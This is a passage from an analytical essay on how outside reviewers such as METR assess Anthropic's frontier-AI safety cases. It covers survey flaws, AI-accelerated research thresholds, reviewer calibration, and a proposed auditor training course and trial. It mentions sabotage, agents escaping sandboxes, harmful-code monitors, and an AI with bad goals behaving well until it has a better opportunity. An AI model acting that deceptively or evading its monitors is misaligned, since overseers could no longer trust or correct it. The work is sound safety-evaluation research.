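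METR also objected to the wording. Staff learned from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. This wording could nudge people towards the reassuring answer.

A more specialised criticism came from METR's own research. Its randomised trials of how AI tools affect programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge AI's effects on their own work. It especially doubted that people who had spent little time with a model could estimate how much it could do with better tools. Someone with general training in critical thinking might have asked whether 16 employees were enough, but would have been less likely to know that a much larger group might also be miscalibrated.

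Finally, METR gave a clear example of threat anticipation by arguing that Anthropic had considered too narrow a danger. AI might do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. Although this would not be full automation, it could speed up progress enormously and bring the same risks.

The mixture suggests that people could learn some parts of such a review quickly. A short lesson in survey design could cover the missing answer, the 50% option and the leading headings. METR rated the first two as significant, so a novice with access to the survey could have contributed something useful. The doubt about self-reports and the point about partial automation depended on years of work in the field.

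### When the conclusion is true but the case is weak

METR nevertheless accepted the report's conclusion. Its ratings of three central claims show how it could do so:

| Anthropic's claim | Is the reasoning sound? | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields. | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now. | Significant issues | Uncertain |
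| The risk of a catastrophe from such automation is very low. | Significant issues | Yes |

METR was uncertain about the middle step but agreed with the conclusion for other reasons. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields. The model had also been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating research in any of the dangerous fields. METR says that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

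A reviewer has to judge whether a safety case's claim is true and whether the case gives adequate grounds for believing it. These judgments can differ, because a weak case can be made for a safe system and a careful case can turn out wrong through bad luck. Suppose that 95 of every 100 systems that come up for review are safe. A reviewer who approves all 100 without opening a document will be right 95 times, but will have learned nothing about any of the arguments. A training study that scored reviewers only on whether the systems later caused harm would reward this behaviour.

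METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in October, March and May. That record alone doesn't show whether METR can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, because a reviewer who agreed with everything would have the same record. The ratings of individual claims, which vary, and the errors that Anthropic corrected are better evidence of discernment.

A weak argument matters even when its conclusion is true, because the company is likely to use it again. Claude Opus 4.6 passed a survey in which the most reassuring answer was "less than 50%". A later model could pass the same survey even if staff thought there was a 45% chance that it could replace a researcher. If reviewers had approved the argument because the first model turned out to be harmless, they would have little basis for objecting to it the next time.

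### Evidence that arrives after the decision

In March, METR also relied on events after release. It said it would have been less confident in its conclusion about sabotage if Claude Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

This resembles the argument from the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, but its strength depends on the claim it is used to support. It is reasonable evidence about what a model can do, because many people outside Anthropic were trying to get as much work out of Claude Opus 4.6 as they could, and somebody would probably have said so if it had been able to take over a whole field of research. It is weaker evidence about what a model would choose to do, since an AI with bad goals might behave well until it had a better opportunity. A few weeks is also too short to show that a harm is rare.

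A reviewer who has to decide before release cannot use this evidence, however strong it is. METR began its review of the research section on 6 March, when the model was already public. METR says that without the outside evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information and, if Anthropic had not provided enough, called some of the problems critical. The same document might therefore have failed a review in early February and passed one in May. Anyone using these reports to train reviewers would need to hide what happened afterwards, because trainees could otherwise reach the right verdict without judging the argument.

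METR's verdicts are also hard to score. METR criticised the survey for offering no answer more precise than "less than 50%", yet in its own October and May reviews it described the risk as "low" or "very low" without giving a number. No one can tell from those words whether METR is well calibrated. In the October review, METR advised Anthropic to make more predictions about its models' performance before testing them. Reviewers could do the same, such as by stating the chance that a company's next model will pass a particular test.

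### Disagreement over the August report

Anthropic's later reports are more explicit. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists eight numbered claims about misaligned models, including "Threat modeling is sufficient". This gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge, that the list of threats is complete. The table of contents also lists a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the assessment.

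METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's Risk Report under different conditions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's internal version, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review, as it could the one published in May, but it made no redactions. The reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

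METR had extensive access to other private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the company could plausibly have already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

The dispute appears to be about how much AI is speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's policy sets a threshold, reached when its models' abilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, plausibly because of AI automation. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic's public report said the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put the central estimate just below two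 and called a figure above two plausible. Brinsa also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

The public wording may describe the central estimate fairly, but it leaves out the uncertainty. If the estimate is 1.97 and the typical error is 0.2 in either direction (an error size invented for illustration), there is about a 44% chance that the true figure is above two. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which would reduce that chance, but hardly by enough to make "not yet" all a regulator needed to know. A well-calibrated reviewer would report the probability of having crossed the line, especially when the line exists to give early warning.

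In May, METR objected that AI could greatly speed up research long before it automated all of it. Six months later, that possibility was the main question. According to Cotra's summary of METR's new findings, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and AI automation is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

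This is a rare chance to check an AI reviewer's objection against later events, and it counts in METR's favour. But it is only one success, METR also carried out the later assessment, and many other people had expected AI to speed up research. Judging how well METR anticipates threats would require checking all of its objections, including those that came to nothing.

Outsiders cannot fully check the new findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure what to make of it.

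The conclusion may well be true, but the public has seen little of the support for it and has to rely on METR's skill and independence. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, read the public version as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR said in its own review only that this was plausible.

Anthropic had addressed part of the problem in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. The update says evaluators need independence, including holding no equity in the company, and expertise, including understanding how tests of AI models can go wrong. Wider access changes which skills matter most. The DeepMind reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing information the developer had not published. A reviewer who can open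 almost any file has to decide which ones to read, and to recognise that a blank in a spreadsheet of 16 answers is worth asking about.

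## A training programme for AI reviewers and how to test it

Few people can do what METR's reviewers did at Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, wants more professionals who combine deep technical knowledge of AI with expertise in an area such as biosecurity or cybersecurity. It says this combination is rare and needs dedicated training. Research in other fields gives a fair idea of what to teach reviewers, but the first company or regulator to offer such a course should run it as an experiment.

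### Who would take the course

According to Stan, six companies pledged to hire an outside auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety, both by 31 December. The auditors and the internal teams need different training. An outside auditor may know a lot about auditing and little about how a language model behaves under test. A lab's own staff know the models well, but they share their colleagues' assumptions and answer to the same managers.

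Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. Since one person or firm may not have all of this expertise, they suggest that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and bring in specialists. Their basic certificate would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could add endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity or the testing of dangerous abilities. They see academic researchers, including graduate students, as a promising source of recruits.

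Published standards give little guidance on how to judge a safety argument. ISO (2025) sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems, which are a company's policies and procedures for handling AI. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006*, the British edition, includes competence criteria for the certifiers' staff. But a company can have good procedures and still write a bad safety case. *Best Practice* (2026), written for outside evaluators by NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, explains how to choose, run and debug automated tests, but not how to interpret the results. Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord behind the companies' pledges doesn't define who is qualified to assess them. She is right, though she runs a firm that sells such assessments and so has an interest in strict qualifications.

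The Frontier Model Forum provides the closest thing to a job description. It says people who review a whole safety argument should know the relevant danger, have experience with structured safety arguments, be independent enough to challenge assumptions, and be able to anticipate how someone could exploit the system. They should also recognise common errors, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. These requirements would make a reasonable syllabus, but the programme would still need a way to test who had learned it.

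### Why expert opinion makes a poor answer key

Marking a trainee's review by comparing it with an expert's works only if experts agree with each other, and a recent study suggests that they often don't. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to judge 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their scores.

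The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. People who chose at random would agree about half the time.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

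Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, which comes from combining discussion with a filter for strong confidence. Discussion did not raise agreement across all judgements. Among strongly confident judgements, the increase from 59% to 68% could easily be due to chance, because there were only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. Those 65 were fewer than a fifth of the total, so a teacher who kept only these would have no answer key for the less clear cases, where trainees most need help.

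In 17% of the disagreements in the researchers' recorded discussions, one person had misread the proposal, and in 9% one person didn't know about relevant earlier work. A course could reduce both. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21% from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty.

Experts might agree more often about whether a step in a safety case is sound than about which of two research proposals is more worthwhile. But they could agree and still be wrong, because all of them could overlook the same defeater. Brundage and colleagues propose checking whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. That would expose careless auditors, but not a mistake that the whole profession makes.

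### How to plant a flaw

A teacher who inserts the errors knows where they are without relying on expert judgement. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, inserted errors on a large scale to test whether AI models can judge experiments. They took prominent machine learning papers and had a language model write a description of one experiment from each. The model then planned a single flaw and edited the description to include it. A typical description was about 1,050 words, and a typical edit changed 2% of the text.

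Language models then checked each pair of descriptions. The original had to match the paper, the edit had to change the experiment someone would run, and a reader had to be able to detect the flaw without seeing the paper. The wording could not reveal which version was altered. If a pair failed, the system tried once to repair it and discarded it if that didn't work. The final set had 1,858 pairs.

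People with graduate training in machine learning then checked a sample of 210 pairs. They first chose the sounder version in each pair without knowing which was the original, then saw the intended flaw and decided whether it was real and serious. They accepted 166 of the 210. The sample had a higher proportion of hard pairs than the full set, and after adjusting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the full set is valid. In a reviewer test with nine flaws of this quality, about one would not be a real flaw. Only one person checked each pair, but a training study should use at least three.

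In most of the rejected pairs, the checkers agreed that the edit had changed the method but not that it had clearly made the experiment worse. The same could easily happen with a safety case, so a planted flaw has to invalidate the step it is in. Cutting the escape runs from 400 to 300 wouldn't be enough, because it weakens the evidence slightly but a reviewer who accepts the smaller number hasn't made a mistake.

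The first three rows below adapt kinds of flaw that Ebadian and colleagues used. The last row is an addition, because their method alters what a text contains and reviewers also have to notice what is missing.

| Kind of flaw | Sound passage | Altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement doesn't match the claim | The monitor blocked 97 of 100 pieces of harmful code before they reached a product. | The monitor flagged 97 of 100 pieces of harmful code. |
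| The test reuses old data | Staff wrote the 100 pieces after engineers had finished building the monitor. | Staff took the 100 pieces from the examples that engineers had used to build the monitor. |
| Two things changed at once | The new agent escaped less often than the old one in the same sandbox. | The new agent, in a stronger sandbox, escaped less often than the old one. |
| A threat is missing | The case covers escapes, harmful code and leaked passwords. | The case covers escapes and harmful code. |

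The AI models sometimes preferred the flawed version because it was more specific, more open about its methods or closer to common practice. Nobody has checked whether people do the same on these pairs, but a test should include some flawed passages that are more detailed than the sound ones. It should also present one document at a time, as in a real review. Every model was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate when it scored each version separately than when it could compare the two.

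### AI assistants and the loss of practice

Reviewers will probably use AI to help them, and there is good evidence that it can. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The best AI reviewer, which used GPT-5.2, made criticisms that were correct, significant and backed by enough evidence 60% of the time, compared with 48% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms made points that no human had raised. Developers have since released much stronger models.

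However, two AI reviewers made similar criticisms more often than two humans did (21% compared with 3%), so adding a second and third AI model to a panel would bring less variety than adding people. The AI reviewers also lost track of material spread over long papers and their supplements, and exaggerated minor problems. Both weaknesses would matter in a safety case of several hundred pages. Like most studies of reviewers, this one had no list of all the real flaws, so it can't show what the humans and the AI models both missed.

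An assistant can also make its user less careful. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites research in which people with an imperfect aid missed problems it had not flagged. Experts did this too, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Warning reviewers not to trust the AI too much is therefore unlikely to be enough. It would be safer to make them submit their own objections before they can open the assistant's list.

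Over time, people who rely on a tool may lose the skill itself. Gan and Gan describe a study of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths that can become cancerous. After clinics introduced AI assistance, the detection rate in procedures done without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences between patients or in the doctors' effort could explain some of the fall. Among 126 airline pilots, recent flying predicted manual landing performance better than total experience did.

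Gan and Gan also use a mathematical model to show why a better tool can make this worse. In one illustration, an organisation with a weak automatic checker catches 87% of errors while the checker works and 75% when it first fails. An organisation with an excellent checker catches 99% while it works, but its staff stop practising because practice seems hardly worthwhile, and they catch only 22% when the checker fails. These numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from real organisations.

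Aviation and nuclear power require recent practice to maintain skills. American airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days, and reactor operators have to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. AI auditors could review one short safety case without assistance every three months. If the case contained planted flaws, the exercise would also measure whether their skill was declining.

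### What the course would contain

The programme in the table has the same five parts for both groups. "Tested elsewhere" means that researchers have measured something similar in another field.

| Part | Outside auditors | Lab staff | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical grounding | Run a small safety test on a model and find the fault in its records. | Map the claims, evidence and assumptions in a safety case. | Untested |
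| Past failures | Write objections to an old case, then learn what happened. | Do the same with the company's own incidents and near misses. | Partly tested elsewhere: feedback with explanations helped student auditors. |
| Specific reading tasks | Read one case as the person who has to design its tests, and another as an attacker. | Model the threats to the team's own system, then review another team's case. | Tested elsewhere: software developers found more errors when they had a role or procedure. |
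| Independent first reading | Submit objections before talking to colleagues or using AI. | Submit them to someone outside the project. | Partly tested elsewhere: software teams lost some faults in meetings that a member had already found. |
| Scored forecasts | Put a probability on each objection and on the results of repeated tests. | Predict the company's next test results. | Tested elsewhere: a short course improved political forecasts, though everyone also got outcome feedback. |

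Nobody has tested the five parts together, and their combined benefit may be smaller than the sum of their separate benefits. For example, a reviewer who already has a good reading task may gain little from forecasting practice.

For auditors, technical grounding should probably take the most time, although it has the least experimental support. The reading tasks are quick to teach, and the NASA developers learned theirs in a single session. Learning how a test of an AI model can go wrong takes longer, and the other parts of the programme depend on it. This grounding should be practical. For example, an instructor could hand out the records of 50 test runs, including 12 in which a software fault kept the model from seeing its own results, and ask whether the other 38 still support the claim.

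Planted flaws would also give auditors the prompt feedback that their work lacks. If a trainee gives each of ten objections an 80% chance of being right and the instructor accepts only five, the trainee learns the same afternoon that 80% was too high. Some objections will identify real flaws that nobody planted, so the instructor has to judge any objection that isn't on the answer key on its merits. The number of planted flaws should also vary, and some documents should have none. Otherwise trainees will learn to expect a certain number and keep objecting until they reach it.

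The programme for lab staff can be shorter, because the participants already work with the models. In New York, city staff proposed useful defences for systems they knew well after two hours of threat modelling, though the study had no control group. Labs can also offer faster feedback than auditors usually get. A team that runs safety tests every week could predict each result and have a useful track record within a few months.

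Staff face a harder problem after they find a flaw, because the people who wrote the safety case may talk them out of objecting. Someone with authority to delay a launch should receive their first objections directly, before that can happen. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Ferentinos and colleagues, 2025) discusses a separate department that could do this job. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal auditors independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance on their own. Trained staff could still catch errors months before an outside auditor arrives, when the errors are easier to fix.

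### A trial of the course

Researchers could test the auditors' programme on graduate students and other recruits who know some machine learning but have never reviewed a safety case. Everyone would first review one document, and then the researchers would randomly assign half of them to the course. The control group would spend the same number of hours reading and reviewing safety cases without instruction or an answer key.

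The documents would be shortened versions of real safety cases, each with 29 steps. Three experts would first check every step and repair or remove any that one of them doubted. The researchers would then make two versions of each document and add flaws to a different nine steps in each. Half of each group would read each version. Some reviewers would therefore see a sound form of 18 of the steps where others saw a flawed one, so the researchers could tell whether people objected to the flaw or would have objected to that passage anyway.

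Reviewers who know that a document contains errors may read it more suspiciously than they would at work. Each session should therefore include a second, shorter case with no planted flaws, and reviewers should be told only that a document may contain errors. Two markers who don't know which group a reviewer was in would count an objection as a hit only if it gave the right reason. They would count objections to sound steps as false alarms.

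False alarms matter because reviewers can catch more flaws just by objecting more often. Suppose that untrained reviewers object to 30% of the altered steps and 10% of the sound ones, and that trained reviewers object to 45% of the altered steps. Standard signal detection theory assumes that a reviewer objects whenever their doubt about a step passes some threshold. An untrained reviewer who only lowered that threshold could also reach 45%, but would then object to about 19% of the sound steps. The course has taught people to tell sound steps from altered ones only if their false alarms stay well below 19%.

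The reviewers would read a new document a week after the course and a second one six months later. Each reviewer would get the documents in a random order, so that the researchers would not mistake a document's difficulty for forgetting. To test whether the training transfers, the last session should include a kind of argument that the course never covered, such as one that relies on the company's safeguards instead of on the model being too weak to cause harm.

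The final session could also test how reviewers work with AI. Half of the reviewers would submit their own objections to one more document, then receive an AI assistant's list of objections that omitted three of the planted flaws. The other half would get the list before reading the document. If the second group found fewer of the three omitted flaws, that would be good evidence for having reviewers read independently first.

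### How many reviewers the trial needs

Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise in hits from 30% to 45%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (two-sided). If every judgement were independent, the number they would need in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.375 × 0.625) + 0.84 × √(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55)]² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 162

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, and 0.375 is the average of the two hit rates. With nine flaws per reviewer, 162 judgements would take only 18 people. But judgements by the same person are not independent, because someone who finds one flaw is more likely to find the next. The intraclass correlation measures this. It is 0 if reviewers are all equally good, and 1 if each reviewer finds either every flaw or none. The researchers have to multiply the 162 by:

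1 + (9 − 1) × intraclass correlation

With a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.8, so each group needs about 292 judgements, or 33 reviewers judging nine flaws each.

| Intraclass correlation | Reviewers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 47 |
| 0.3 | 62 |

A value near 0.1 is plausible, since the spread of scores among the *BMJ*'s reviewers implies about 0.12. Recruiting more people would help more than giving each person more to read. If each reviewer's material contained 18 flaws instead of nine, the trial would still need 25 reviewers per group.

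To detect a rise in the false-alarm rate from 10% to 19%, with 20 sound steps per reviewer and the same correlation, the researchers need about 35 people in each group. If a quarter of the participants drop out before the six-month test, the researchers should start with 47 in each group, or 94 in total. They would need more if the course had a smaller effect. For an improvement like the one in the *BMJ* trial, from 24% to 35%, about 54 people in each group would have to finish.

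These figures allow for differences between reviewers but not for differences between flaws. If everyone read the same nine flaws, a course that happened to discuss two of them would look better than it was. Using several documents with two versions each reduces this risk, and the people who write the flaws should not see the course material.

A trial of the programme for lab staff would have to assign whole teams to training, because colleagues who sit together would pass on what they had learned. A company could train half of its teams in March and the rest in September, and compare the two groups before the second round of training. It could measure how many planted flaws reviewers found, and how many of the doubts in their private first notes reached the person who approved the launch.
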